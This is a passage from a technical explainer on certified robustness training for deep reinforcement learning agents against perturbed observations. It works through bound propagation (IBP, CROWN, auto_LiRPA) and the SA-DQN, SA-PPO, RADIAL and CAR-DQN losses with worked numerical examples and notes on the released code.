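Q₂ − Q₁ ≤ 0.19375 − 0.375x₁ − 1.625x₂.

Both coefficients are negative, so the right-hand side is largest at x₁ = 0.15 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals −0.025. The true maximum is −0.1, and IBP gives a bound of +0.1. Using a straight line loosens the bound, but it is still negative, which proves that the action stays the same.

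Treating the two states of the uncertain neuron h₂ separately would give the exact answer. Q₂ − Q₁ is at most −0.1 if h₂ is active and at most −0.15 if it is inactive. *Fast and Complete* uses backward bounds inside this kind of search, called branch and bound. The number of cases can double with every uncertain neuron, so exact verification is too slow to use at each training step.

### IBP+Backward and auto_LiRPA

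CROWN needs the limits l and u for every hidden neuron before it can choose the lines. It is slow because it calculates these limits with further backward passes, one for each neuron. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that linear bounds of this general type can make training hundreds of times slower.

Their solution, CROWN-IBP, combines the two methods. A forward pass with IBP computes the intervals for the hidden neurons, and a single backward pass then runs from the outputs to the inputs. For the small network this gives the same result as full CROWN, because the IBP intervals in its only hidden layer are exact. In deeper networks the IBP intervals are wider than necessary, so more neurons count as uncertain and their lines lie further from the ReLU curve.

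The backward pass takes more computation as the number of outputs grows. That is a problem for image classifiers with hundreds of classes, but less of one here because Atari games have at most 18 actions and Hopper has three motors.

The SA methods use this combination under the name IBP+Backward. They get it from auto_LiRPA, a software library that computes linear bounds for almost any network. LiRPA stands for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis". *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) introduced the library. Before that, researchers had to derive the bounds by hand for each type of network. The SA methods use the library as a black box that takes a function and a perturbation set and returns an upper bound. The function doesn't have to be the network's output itself, so the library can also bound the difference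 between two Q-values or a squared change in the mean action.

Xu and colleagues also introduced loss fusion, which bounds the training loss, a single number, instead of bounding every class separately. The backward pass then starts from one output regardless of the number of classes. With loss fusion, IBP+Backward takes about three times as long as an ordinary forward pass.

### Training on a bound

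The bounds consist of matrix products, absolute values and simple functions such as ReLU, so software can differentiate them with respect to the network's weights, as it does with an ordinary loss.

In the small network at (1.0, 0.2), call the weight of x₂ in the second neuron w, which is currently −1. IBP's upper limit on h₂ is

(1.0 + 0.2w) + 0.1(1 + |w|).

The first bracket is the center of the interval and the rest is its radius. Lowering w reduces the center twice as fast as it increases the radius. The derivative of the bound at w = −1 is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so gradient descent lowers w. At w = −1.5, the bound on Q₂ − Q₁ has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05. Training continues this way until the bound is low enough or the ordinary loss starts to pull the weights back.

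If training lowers the upper bound to some value, the true maximum can be no higher than that value. Gradient search offers no such guarantee, because it may miss a worse observation that an adversary could use. The SA paper slightly overstates the guarantee when it says that minimizing the bound is guaranteed to minimize the original penalty, because the weights with the lowest bound may not have the lowest true maximum. A loose bound can also penalize a network that is already steady, as IBP does in the small example.

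The guarantee also applies only to the weights used to compute the bounds, so certifying the trained agent's actions requires recomputing the bounds with the final weights.

### Tight bounds and successful training

In experiments with image classifiers in 2018 and 2019, training with looser bounds sometimes produced better networks than training with tighter ones. Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers with IBP alone and compared them with earlier classifiers trained on more sophisticated linear bounds. They measured verified error, the share of test images for which a verifier cannot rule out a wrong answer. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, IBP reduced this error from 19.32% to 8.05% at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, it reduced the error from 78.22% to 67.96% at ε = 8/255.

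Their explanation is that the network adapts to the bound. Training on IBP favors weights that give tight intervals, which fits the difference Fischer and colleagues found between standard and provably trained agents.

The adaptation is specific to IBP, as Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 when they trained four-layer classifiers with IBP and verified them with both methods:

| Dataset and ε | Verified error with IBP | Verified error with CROWN |
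|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% |

CROWN usually gives tighter bounds than IBP, but here it does worse in every row. Uncertain neurons can cause this. If such a neuron's input lies between −0.15 and 0.25, IBP gives a lower bound of 0 on its output, but CROWN's lower line with slope 1 goes down to −0.15. Errors like this can add up across many uncertain neurons, and a larger ε makes more neurons uncertain.

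Training on linear bounds can also work poorly when the perturbation radius ε is large. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with an earlier linear method while raising ε from 0 to 0.3. The weights in one layer stayed about the same size until ε reached about 0.2, then began to shrink, and the verified error rose at around the same time. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the error did not rise much. The researchers conjecture that linear bounds restrict the weights too much at large radii for the network to fit the data.

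IBP works poorly at the start of training, when the network has not yet adapted and the intervals are extremely wide. In the 2019 experiments, training on these intervals alone often diverged. CROWN-IBP uses a weighted average of the IBP bound and the backward bound, and this average is also a valid bound. The SA methods also mix the two, in proportions that change over training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP reduced the verified error from 55.88% with IBP to 46.03%. This is the result closest to the Atari setting, where ε is 1/255, although a classifier learns from fixed labels and a DQN learns from targets that change as it trains.

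The SA paper avoids plain IBP because it has been reported to be unstable. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, successfully trained their RADIAL agents with plain IBP on Atari and MuJoCo, so IBP doesn't always make reinforcement learning unstable. But RADIAL also uses a different loss, so this result doesn't show how SA-DQN would have performed with IBP alone.

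### What the computation costs

IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the network, one for the centers and one for the radii. Gradient search needs a forward and a backward pass for every step, so ten steps of SGLD take considerably more computation than IBP. This difference has a limited effect on SA-PPO's training time because the policy networks are small, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and in many environments the physics simulation takes up most of the training time.

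Atari networks are larger, and there the penalty slows training noticeably. The published times are rough figures for 6 million frames on a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card:

| Method | Training time |
|---|---|
| DQN | 15 hours |
| SA-DQN with gradient search | 40 hours |
| SA-DQN with IBP+Backward bounds | 50 hours |

SA-DQN trains without the penalty for the first 1.5 million frames, so these totals understate how much the penalty slows training. Standard DQN takes about 2.5 hours per million frames. Once the penalty is active, a million frames take about 8 hours with gradient search and about 10 hours with bounds. Over the whole run, computing a guaranteed upper bound takes 25% more time than gradient search, which provides no guarantee. Oikarinen and colleagues report that RADIAL needs between half and a tenth of the computation of the SA methods, and they chose IBP for its efficiency.

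## SA-DQN: a hinge loss that keeps the chosen action fixed

An adversary can shift a DQN agent's Q-values by perturbing its observations within the perturbation set, but the agent's action changes only if another action gets the highest Q-value. SA-DQN's penalty therefore depends on the gaps between Q-values rather than on the values themselves.

### From a step function to a hinge

For a DQN agent, the total variation distance in Theorem 5 can only be 0 or 1, depending on whether the action stays the same. Gradient descent cannot reduce such a quantity. A small change in the network's weights almost always leaves the distance exactly where it was, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for improvement. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* replaces the step with a penalty that changes gradually:

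R(s) = max{ max over ŝ ∈ B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c }

Here a\* is the action with the highest Q-value at the true observation s, and a is any other action. The expression in square brackets is the Q-value of a minus that of a\* at the perturbed observation ŝ. Its maximum is positive exactly when some allowed perturbation gives another action a higher Q-value than a\*. The positive constant c sets the size of the penalty's safety margin.

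The formula takes a\* at the true observation because that is the action the agent would choose without an adversary. If it took the best action at ŝ instead, no other action could have a higher Q-value there, so the lead would never be positive, even if the adversary had made the agent switch actions.

With c = 0, the penalty would stop affecting training once no other action could have a higher Q-value than a\* anywhere in the perturbation set, and the next weight update could easily put one of them ahead. With a positive c, the penalty continues to push a\*'s Q-value above the others until it leads by at least c everywhere in the set. Beyond that point the penalty stays at −c and no longer pushes the Q-values apart.

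This is the hinge loss from support vector machines, a classic type of classifier, apart from a shift and a change of scale. It also has a direct connection to the step function it replaces:

share of states where the adversary can change the action ≤ 1 + (average of R)/c

If the adversary can change the action at a state, R is at least 0 there and the state contributes at least 1 to the right-hand side. Every other state contributes at least 0. With γ = 0.99, the averaged version of Theorem 5 is useful only when the adversary can change the action at fewer than 1% of states. To guarantee this, the average penalty would have to be below −0.99c, and the average would have to be taken over the states the trained agent visits, not those in its memory of past play.

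### Algorithm 7, step by step

The agent plays on true observations throughout training. Nobody attacks it while it plays, and its memory contains no perturbed observations, unlike in the adversarial training that Behzadan and Munir tested. The perturbations enter only when the algorithm computes the loss:

1. Draw a batch of 32 transitions from a memory that holds up to 200,000.
2. For each state in the batch, find a\* with the current network.
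3. Compute the usual target y from the reward and the older copy of the network. If the game ended at this step, the target is just the reward.
4. Compute the ordinary loss from the difference between y and Q(s, a), where a is the action the agent took at the time.
5. For each action other than a\*, compute an upper bound u on its lead over a\* within the perturbation set, using bound propagation.
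6. Take the largest u for each state, replace it with −c if it is lower than that, and add up the results.
7. Add κ times this sum to the ordinary losses, divide by the batch size and take a gradient step.

The ordinary loss is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a few very wrong estimates cannot dominate an update. Pong has six actions, so step 5 computes five bounds per state, or 160 for the batch. Algorithm 7 also allows gradient search in place of the bounds.

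For a given transition, the ordinary loss and the penalty may concern different actions. The ordinary loss corrects the Q-value of the action the agent took when it recorded the transition, perhaps at random and perhaps long ago. The penalty trains the network so that the action it currently gives the highest Q-value keeps the highest value when the observation is perturbed.

Suppose two competing actions have bounds u = +0.3 and u = −0.7, and c is 0.1. The larger bound is 0.3, so the penalty is 0.3. Its gradient depends only on the first bound, so training pushes that bound down. Once the first bound has fallen to −0.2, the penalty is max{−0.2, −0.1} = −0.1 and its gradient is zero. From then on, only the ordinary loss changes the network at this state, unless later updates push a bound back above −0.1.

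With κ = 0.01, the penalty of 0.3 adds only 0.003 to the loss. If the Q-value of the recorded action is 0.2 below its target, the Huber loss is 0.02 and its gradient with respect to that Q-value has magnitude 0.2, compared with 0.01 for the penalty. The penalty therefore has little influence where the estimates are far from their targets, but it can determine the update where they are close.

### What the released code does

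The researchers published a reference implementation, *SA DQN*, which they describe as mostly a proof of concept. They recommend tuning only κ, for which they tried 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. In the paper they call c a small positive constant, but the code sets it to 1 by default. The Atari experiments clip every reward to between −1 and 1, so a margin of 1 equals the largest reward the agent can get in a single step.

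The code also makes the hinge optional. When it works with bounds, its default is a cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers. With a\* as the correct label and the bounds u as the scores of the other actions, this loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(u)),

where the sum runs over all actions except a\*. For u = +0.3 and −0.7, it is about 1.05, and it falls to 0.84 once the first bound has dropped to −0.2. Unlike the hinge, it continues to push at that point, and it pushes on both actions. It has no floor at which it stops, although the push fades as the bounds fall. The SA paper says that other losses such as cross-entropy are possible, so this default is consistent with the method.

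The gradient-search version in the code differs from Algorithm 7 in a more important way. Algorithm 7 applies the floor of −c to each state separately, while the code adds up the other actions' leads over a\* for all 32 states before applying the floor. With c = 1, the penalty disappears once the total falls below −1, an average of about −0.03 per state. A single state where a\* leads by 5 can cancel ten states where the adversary can put another action ahead by 0.4. The code also doesn't divide the total by the batch size, so the same κ has 32 times as much weight as in the bound-based version with the hinge. If the published gradient-search agents came from this code, their training differed from that of the bound-based agents in more than the method of finding the worst case.

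The SA paper says that its agents use Double DQN, which reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate returns by having the current network select the next action and the older copy evaluate it. But the ordinary loss in Algorithm 7 uses the older copy for both steps, as in plain DQN. The code does the same, and the Double DQN target appears only in a commented-out block.

### A certificate for each action

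The bounds used in training can also prove that perturbations won't change a trained agent's action at a given state. If every u at that state is negative, no allowed perturbation can make another action's Q-value as high as that of a\*, so the agent still takes a\*. If the largest u is exactly 0, another action can at most tie with a\*, and the proof still holds as long as the agent resolves ties in favor of a\*.

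In the worked case, u = −0.2 and −0.7 certify the action, while u = +0.3 does not settle whether the action can change, because the bound may be loose. The hinge is stricter than the certificate. With c = 1, training still penalizes a state whose largest bound is −0.2, even though that state is certified.

The action certification rate is the share of steps in test episodes that have such a proof. If it is 100%, the proof extends to the whole episode, as the SA paper points out for some of its agents. The adversary cannot change the first action, so the agent reaches the same second state as it would without an attack, and the same holds for each later step. The total reward is therefore the same with and without an attack, given the same starting conditions and random events.

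This argument no longer holds when only 99.9% of actions are certified. In an episode of 1,000 steps, that leaves one action without a proof. If the adversary changes that action, the agent may reach states that never occurred in the test episode, and the other 999 certificates don't cover those states. A high certification rate therefore does not by itself guarantee a score.

Other certificates bound the return itself. Policy smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the agent's observations and gives a lower bound on its expected return under attack. According to *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), a paper on training agents for such certificates, the guaranteed return quickly falls to zero as the perturbation radius grows. It is also well below the same agent's return without the added noise.

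An action certificate proves only that the action is stable, not that it is good. A network that ignores its input and always gives "stay still" the highest value would have a certification rate of 100% in every game but would lose most of them. The proof also covers only the perturbation set used to compute it. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites Korkmaz (2023), who found that even agents trained with SA-DQN or RADIAL are sensitive to certain directions of change that do not depend on the agent's policy.

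### When the penalty works against the agent

The penalty favors whichever action the network currently ranks highest, whether or not that action is the best one. Simple calculations show when this can cause trouble. They are based on the formula rather than on experiments, and they assume that training can adjust each Q-value independently, which is only approximately true of real networks. They also ignore the perturbations and consider only how training changes the Q-values at the true observation.

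The penalty can permanently keep the agent on a wrong action. Suppose "up" is really worth 1.0 and "down" 1.2, but the network currently prefers "up". The ordinary loss raises the estimate for "down" when a transition with that action comes up in training. The penalty lowers it whenever the state comes up, whichever action the agent took. With κ = 0.01, if "down" accounts for less than about 5% of the transitions from that state, the two effects balance before the estimate for "down" overtakes the estimate for "up".

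Such small shares are normal late in training. An agent that chooses at random among six actions 1% of the time, and otherwise takes the one it rates highest, takes each of the other five on about 0.17% of its steps. This is a good reason to let the agent learn without the penalty at first, as SA-DQN does. The danger is smaller for large errors, because the gradient of the ordinary loss grows with the error while the penalty's doesn't. It is also smaller in a real network, where experience from similar states helps correct the estimate.

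Suppose two actions are almost equally good, with true values of 2.10 and 2.08. The ordinary loss is lowest at a gap of 0.02, but the penalty pushes the gap toward c, which is 1 by default in the code. If both actions are equally common in the training data and κ is 0.01, the estimates settle at 2.12 and 2.06, and these errors are harmless. But if the second action makes up only 1% of the data, its estimate falls to about 1.11, where the gap reaches 1 and the penalty stops widening it.

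The estimate for the preferred action rises by only about 0.01, but DQN builds its targets from the highest Q-value at the next state. If the same thing happens in every state, each target includes the error from the next one, and the overestimate grows to about 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. This could change the agent's choices only if the overestimate varied between states, making some future states look better than they are relative to others.

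The hinge also penalizes actions in the wrong order in such cases. It penalizes only the action with the largest u, which is often a close second choice. It doesn't penalize a disastrous action with a slightly smaller u until training has reduced the harmless action's u. The cross-entropy version is better in this respect because it penalizes all the other actions at once, although it still penalizes the one with the largest u most.

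**The rewards have a different scale.** Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged and makes all the true Q-values ten times larger. The squared errors grow by a factor of 100 and the leads of the other actions by a factor of 10, while −c stays where it is. The penalty is then ten times weaker relative to the ordinary loss, and it stops at a margin that is ten times smaller relative to the Q-values. Restoring the original balance requires multiplying both κ and c by 10. (For errors so large that the Huber loss is linear, the ordinary loss also grows only tenfold.)

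Clipping the rewards, as in the Atari experiments, only partly solves this. With γ = 0.99, a game that gives a reward of 1 on every step has Q-values near 100. If the reward comes only every hundredth step, the Q-values stay between about 0.6 and 1.6. A margin of 1 is small in the first game but probably unattainable in the second, where a single action rarely changes the return that much.

The published scores compare complete agents, so we can't use them to determine how often each of these problems occurs. Li and colleagues do argue more generally that earlier methods achieve robustness by enforcing smoothness or unchanged actions, and that this somewhat reduces performance when there is no attack.

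### RADIAL-DQN

Oikarinen and colleagues use similar bounds in a different loss. RADIAL stands for "robust adversarial loss", and its general form is a weighted average:

total loss = w × ordinary loss + (1 − w) × adversarial loss

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. RADIAL propagates bounds through the network to get an interval for each action's Q-value, from Q_low(s, a) to Q_high(s, a), and offers two ways to compute the adversarial loss from these intervals.

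One way is to put an upper limit on the ordinary loss under any allowed perturbation. For a recorded action a with target y, the squared error is largest at one end of the interval:

max{ (y − Q_low(s, a))², (y − Q_high(s, a))² }

If the target is 2.0 and the Q-value at the true observation is 1.9, the ordinary squared error is 0.01. With bounds of 1.6 and 2.3 on the Q-value under perturbation, the squared error is at most 0.16. This RADIAL loss trains the network to estimate the return correctly for every perturbed observation, which is more than the agent needs to act well. If a slightly brighter picture raises all the Q-values by 0.3, the RADIAL loss increases even though the agent's choice stays the same. SA-DQN's penalty doesn't change, because it depends only on the differences between the actions' Q-values.

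The other way is to penalize overlap between the intervals, weighted by how much worse the other action is:

Σ over y of Q_diff(y) × max{0, Q_high(s, y) − Q_low(s, a) + ½ Q_diff(y)}

Here y is an action other than the target, and Q_diff(y) = max{0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)} is how much lower its Q-value is than the target's at the true observation. The last term inside the braces sets a safety margin, as c does in SA-DQN, but this margin depends on the difference between the two actions' Q-values.

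In an example with three actions, the recorded action has a Q-value of 2.0, the other two have 1.9 and 1.0, and each interval extends 0.3 above and below its Q-value.

| Other action | Its greatest possible lead | RADIAL's overlap, with margin | Weight Q_diff | Contribution to RADIAL's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value 1.9 | +0.5 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.055 |
| Q-value 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.100 |

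If we use the greatest possible leads as u, SA-DQN's hinge is 0.5 and depends entirely on the nearly equal action. RADIAL addresses the problem of nearly equal actions directly by putting more weight on the action that would do real harm, even though the intervals already rule out a switch to it. RADIAL's loss also needs less adjustment when rewards are rescaled. Each term is a product of two differences between Q-values, so multiplying the rewards by 10 multiplies both the term and the squared error by 100, and w can stay the same.

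But RADIAL also relies on the network's current estimates. If the network wrongly rates the recorded action far above another one, Q_diff is large and the loss puts more weight on preserving that wrong ranking. When the agent took a poor action at random, Q_diff is zero for every action the network rates higher, so the transition does nothing to protect the agent's preferred action. Once the agent rarely explores, most transitions do protect it.

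### Counting the cost of a switch

Another approach is to change the target that the Q-network learns from, so that it reflects what an adversary could do at the next step. Li and colleagues study this update:

new Q(s, a) = r + γ × expected value of { min over ŝ′ ∈ B(s′) of Q(s′, best action at ŝ′) }

The adversary picks an observation ŝ′, the agent takes the action that looks best there, and the formula uses that action's value at the true next state s′. If the adversary can only make the agent switch from an action worth 2.10 to one worth 2.08, the target falls by about 0.02. If it can force an action worth 0.5, the target falls by almost 1.6. A harmless switch therefore barely lowers the target, whereas SA-DQN's hinge penalizes it heavily. WocaR-RL is based on the same idea. Li and colleagues describe it as estimating the worst-case value and combining that value with the ordinary target,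 and they say it trains more efficiently than earlier methods.

Repeating this update may not converge. The SA paper proves that the corresponding update converges when the policy is fixed and only the adversary adapts. In Li and colleagues' version, the policy changes along with the Q-values, and they show that convergence is no longer guaranteed.

They get around this by assuming that, at every state, the truly best action is the same throughout the perturbation set. The policy that is best without an adversary is then also the best one under attack, so in principle robustness requires no loss of reward. An agent with the exact optimal Q-values would need no penalty. The assumption removes the obstacle in Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, where no policy was best from every state.

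The assumption is plausible for Atari games. When a ball or a car moves, some pixels usually change by far more than one brightness level, so two different game situations are rarely within 1/255 of each other. The assumption is much too strong for continuous readings such as a car's position, because any two positions on a road are connected by a chain of steps smaller than ε. If the best action never changed within a step, it would be the same everywhere on the road, and the driver at the fork would never need to turn left in one place and right in another.

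Li and colleagues argue that exceptions are rare, with a total size of around ε to the power d, where d is the number of coordinates. This estimate is right if ties between the best actions occur only at isolated points, but regions with different best actions usually meet along a whole boundary. For example, if a straight line divides a square with sides of length 1 and ε is 0.01, the states within ε of the line fill about 2% of the square, while the formula gives 0.01%.

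### Why a small average error isn't enough

Ordinary DQN agents are very fragile, even though they are trained to learn the optimal Q-values, which should already give the best protection. Li and colleagues argue that this is because training reduces the average error, while an adversary looks for the largest one.

Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, the best action is always better than the other by 0.5, and ε is 0.01. A network estimates both actions' values correctly except in 50 evenly spaced spikes, each 0.0001 wide, where it overestimates the worse action by 1. The spikes cover 0.5% of the range, so the average error for that action is 0.005 and the agent almost always acts correctly. But every state is within 0.01 of the center of a spike, so the adversary can make the agent choose the wrong action everywhere.

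Li and colleagues prove that in some environments this can happen even when the average error is small, however the average is measured, including by mean squared error. In the same environments, limiting the largest error prevents it, except near the boundaries where the best action changes. The success of attacks on DQN agents is consistent with trained networks containing spikes like these, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

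Their method, CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust deep Q-network), therefore aims to reduce the largest Bellman error, which they call the Bellman infinity-error. A Bellman error is the difference between a Q-value and the target computed from the next state. No algorithm can check every possible state, so CAR-DQN minimizes a computable substitute. This single objective is meant to produce both high returns and robustness, with no separate penalty for changed actions. It avoids SA-DQN's tendency to preserve whatever action the network currently prefers, because the Q-values have to match their targets and not just keep their order.

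The largest Bellman error may have to be very small to guarantee the right choice of action. By a standard result, the largest error in the Q-values is at most the largest Bellman error divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a Bellman error of up to 0.001 allows errors of up to 0.1 in the Q-values. To guarantee the right choice between actions worth 2.10 and 2.08, each Q-value must be accurate to within 0.01, so the Bellman error would have to stay below 0.0001 everywhere. As with Theorem 5, practical training is unlikely to meet the conditions for a guarantee.

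*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the analysis to deep Q-learning with sampled data, where the agent sees some states far more often than others. It also applies the argument to methods that train a policy directly, and again concludes that training should limit the largest error rather than an average.

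## SA-PPO: a bound on the KL divergence between action distributions

SA-DQN's hinge loss protects a single best action, while SA-PPO's KL penalty limits how far an adversary can shift the whole distribution over actions. At a state s, the penalty is

R(s) = max over ŝ ∈ B(s) of D_KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ))

Pinsker's inequality connects the KL divergence between action distributions to Theorem 5. For the Gaussian policies that control simulated robots, bounds on the mean action that the network outputs directly limit this divergence.

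### From two Gaussians to a squared distance

The KL divergence is the average of log[p(a)/q(a)] over actions drawn from the distribution p. Suppose a policy controls k motors with a Gaussian whose mean is μ(s) and whose covariance matrix, which describes the spread, is Σ(s). The divergence between the distributions at s and ŝ is then

½ { log[det Σ(ŝ)/det Σ(s)] + tr[Σ(ŝ)⁻¹ Σ(s)] − k + (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(ŝ)⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) }

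In the common PPO setup, Σ does not depend on the observation, so the adversary cannot change it. The ratio of determinants is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The trace of Σ⁻¹Σ is k, which cancels the −k. Only the last term remains:

½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

Σ is usually diagonal, with one variance σᵢ² for each motor. The divergence is then half the sum of the squared shifts in the motors' mean commands, each divided by that motor's variance.

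If the network also computed the standard deviation from the observation, the adversary could raise the divergence without moving the mean. For one motor, a perturbation that lowers the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25 gives a divergence of 0.81. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 gives only 0.32, because the KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, penalize a symmetric divergence. With a fixed Σ, the KL divergence between two action distributions is the same in either order, so a symmetric penalty would differ from SA-PPO's by at most a constant factor.

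### Bounding the penalty motor by motor

Bound propagation gives a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ on each motor's mean command over the whole perturbation set. The command can move no further than the more distant of the two limits, so

R(s) ≤ ½ Σᵢ max{(uᵢ − μᵢ(s))², (μᵢ(s) − lᵢ)²}/σᵢ²

where the sum runs over the motors.

Suppose a single motor has a mean of 0.2, bounds of 0.1 and 0.5, and a standard deviation of 0.5. The upper bound is farther from the mean, by 0.3, so the penalty is 0.3²/(2 × 0.5²) = 0.18. If training halves the largest distance to 0.15, the penalty falls to 0.045.

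With several motors, the formula adds up deviations that may come from different observations. Suppose one motor's mean is ReLU(x) and another's is ReLU(−x), the true x is 0 and ε is 0.1. Either mean can rise to 0.1, but no single observation raises both, so the formula gives twice the true maximum. With k motors and exact intervals, the bound is at most k times the true maximum, because the largest single term is always attainable. For Hopper's three motors, that is at most a factor of three, though loose intervals can add to the error.

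### Policies that choose among separate actions

A policy for an Atari game outputs one number per action, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a)/Σ_b exp(z_b)

Oikarinen and colleagues bound these probabilities using intervals on the logits. An action's probability is highest when its own logit is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits, and lowest when these are reversed.

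These limits also give a simple bound on the KL penalty. The perturbed probabilities appear in the denominators of the divergence, so replacing each one with its lowest possible value can only raise the result. This bound can be very loose. Suppose two actions have logits of 1.0 and 0, and perturbations can move each logit by 0.2. The actions' probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269, and their lowest possible values are 0.646 and 0.198. The simple bound is then 0.173. The largest divergence that the logit intervals allow is only 0.017, about a tenth of the bound, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 and so cannot both be at their lowest.

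Working with the logits directly gives a tighter bound. The divergence is a convex function of the perturbed logits, so its maximum occurs when each logit is at one end of its interval. Checking every combination of endpoints is easy for two actions, with four combinations, and feasible for Pong's six actions, with 64. A game with 18 actions has 262,144 combinations, so it makes more sense to let auto_LiRPA bound the whole expression at once, although the result is somewhat looser.

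### Lowering the penalty by acting more randomly

In the one-motor example, doubling the standard deviation σ from 0.5 to 1.0 also reduces the penalty from 0.18 to 0.045, although the mean command moves as far as before. In principle, an agent could reduce the penalty by acting more randomly. Training can push the agent to do this only if the implementation lets the gradient of the penalty adjust σ, rather than treating σ as a constant in that term.

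The ordinary loss usually discourages a larger σ, because random motor commands reduce reward. However, PPO implementations often add a bonus for randomness to encourage exploration, and this bonus, like the penalty, tends to increase σ.

A wider spread makes sampled actions harder to influence, so Theorem 5 gives a tighter bound. But researchers often turn off sampling when they test the trained agent and use its mean action, as Andam and colleagues do. The spread then has no effect, and the adversary can still move the command by 0.3. As with DQN, Theorem 5 gives no useful bound for a deterministic agent if the adversary can change its action at all. A low KL penalty is good evidence that such an agent is robust only if the mean moves little.

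Even when the code treats σ as a constant in the penalty, its value affects how large the penalty is. If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 during training, the penalty for the same shift in the mean becomes four times as large, just as it would if κ were quadrupled.

### Algorithm 5, step by step

Algorithm 5 in the SA paper adds the penalty to an otherwise ordinary PPO loop:

1. Run the current policy on true observations and record the states, actions and rewards.
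2. For each recorded step, add up the discounted rewards that followed.
3. Train the value network, which estimates the return from a state, to predict these sums.
4. Use the value network to estimate the advantage of each action taken.
5. For each recorded state, estimate the KL penalty by gradient search with SGLD or compute an upper bound on it.
6. Update the policy on the clipped PPO objective and κ times the average penalty.

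As in SA-DQN, the agent never acts on perturbed observations during training. The value network does not need to be robust to perturbations, since the agent uses it only to learn.

Steps 5 and 6 interact because every change in the policy's weights changes the KL penalty. The penalty compares the new policy's action distributions at two observations, so the code has to recompute it for each batch within an update.

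One could instead compare the old policy at the true observation with the new policy at the perturbed one. This comparison comes up in Andam and colleagues' proof because the recorded states come from the old policy. They report that it worked less well in experiments, and use the triangle inequality to return to the usual penalty.

The policy update printed in Algorithm 5 appears to have a sign error. PPO's clipped objective should be maximized, but the algorithm adds it to an expression that it minimizes. Taken literally, the update would make good actions less likely and bad ones more likely. Clipping would not prevent this, because it limits only changes that improve the objective. For an action with a positive advantage, the printed expression keeps falling until the action's probability reaches zero.

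An agent trained this way would unlearn whatever worked, so the printed sign is almost certainly a misprint. Oikarinen and colleagues write the PPO loss with the minus sign that minimization requires. With that correction, the SA-PPO loss is

−(clipped objective) + κ × (average KL penalty)

### SA-DDPG

Because DDPG's actions are deterministic, SA-DDPG imagines Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ around each one and bases its penalty on the resulting total variation distance. For small shifts, this gives

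√(2/π) × (1/σ) × max over ŝ ∈ B(s) of ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂

where π(s) is the action itself. The printed constant √(2/π) is twice what it should be, because of the missing factor ½ in the 2020 paper's appendix, but halving κ compensates for this exactly. The penalty grows in proportion to the shift, whereas SA-PPO's grows with its square, so halving a shift halves the SA-DDPG penalty and quarters the SA-PPO one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *SA DDPG*, the released code, start from an existing DDPG implementation in the DeepRL library and compute the bounds with auto_LiRPA.

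### RADIAL-PPO

The KL penalty treats all shifts of the same size alike, whether they make the agent act better or worse. RADIAL-PPO uses the advantages that PPO has already estimated to tell the difference. It replaces each recorded action's probability under the new policy with a worst-case value:

- If the action's advantage is zero or positive, RADIAL-PPO uses the lowest probability that any allowed perturbation could give it.
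- If the advantage is negative, it uses the highest.

Putting these values into the ordinary PPO loss gives an upper limit on that loss under any allowed perturbation. Oikarinen and colleagues add this limit to the ordinary loss with weights w and 1 − w, as in RADIAL-DQN. Only the new policy needs bounds, because the agent collected its experience using true observations.

For a Gaussian policy, the density of a recorded action a depends on its distance from the mean μ, measured by (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ). The KL penalty uses the same quadratic form, but measures the distance from the perturbed mean to the unperturbed mean instead of to the recorded action. The density is lowest when the mean is at the end of its interval furthest from the action, and highest when the mean is as close to the action as the interval allows.

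In the one-motor example, suppose the agent took the action 0.6:

| Mean command | Density of the action 0.6 | Ratio to the density without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no attack) | 0.579 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 (furthest) | 0.484 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 (closest) | 0.782 | 1.35 |

At the start of an update, when the new policy still equals the old one, an advantage of +1 gives an ordinary loss of −1 and a worst-case loss of −0.84. Training can lower the worst-case loss by moving the interval's lower end towards 0.6. An advantage of −1 gives an ordinary loss of +1 and a worst-case loss of +1.35, and training moves the upper end away from 0.6.

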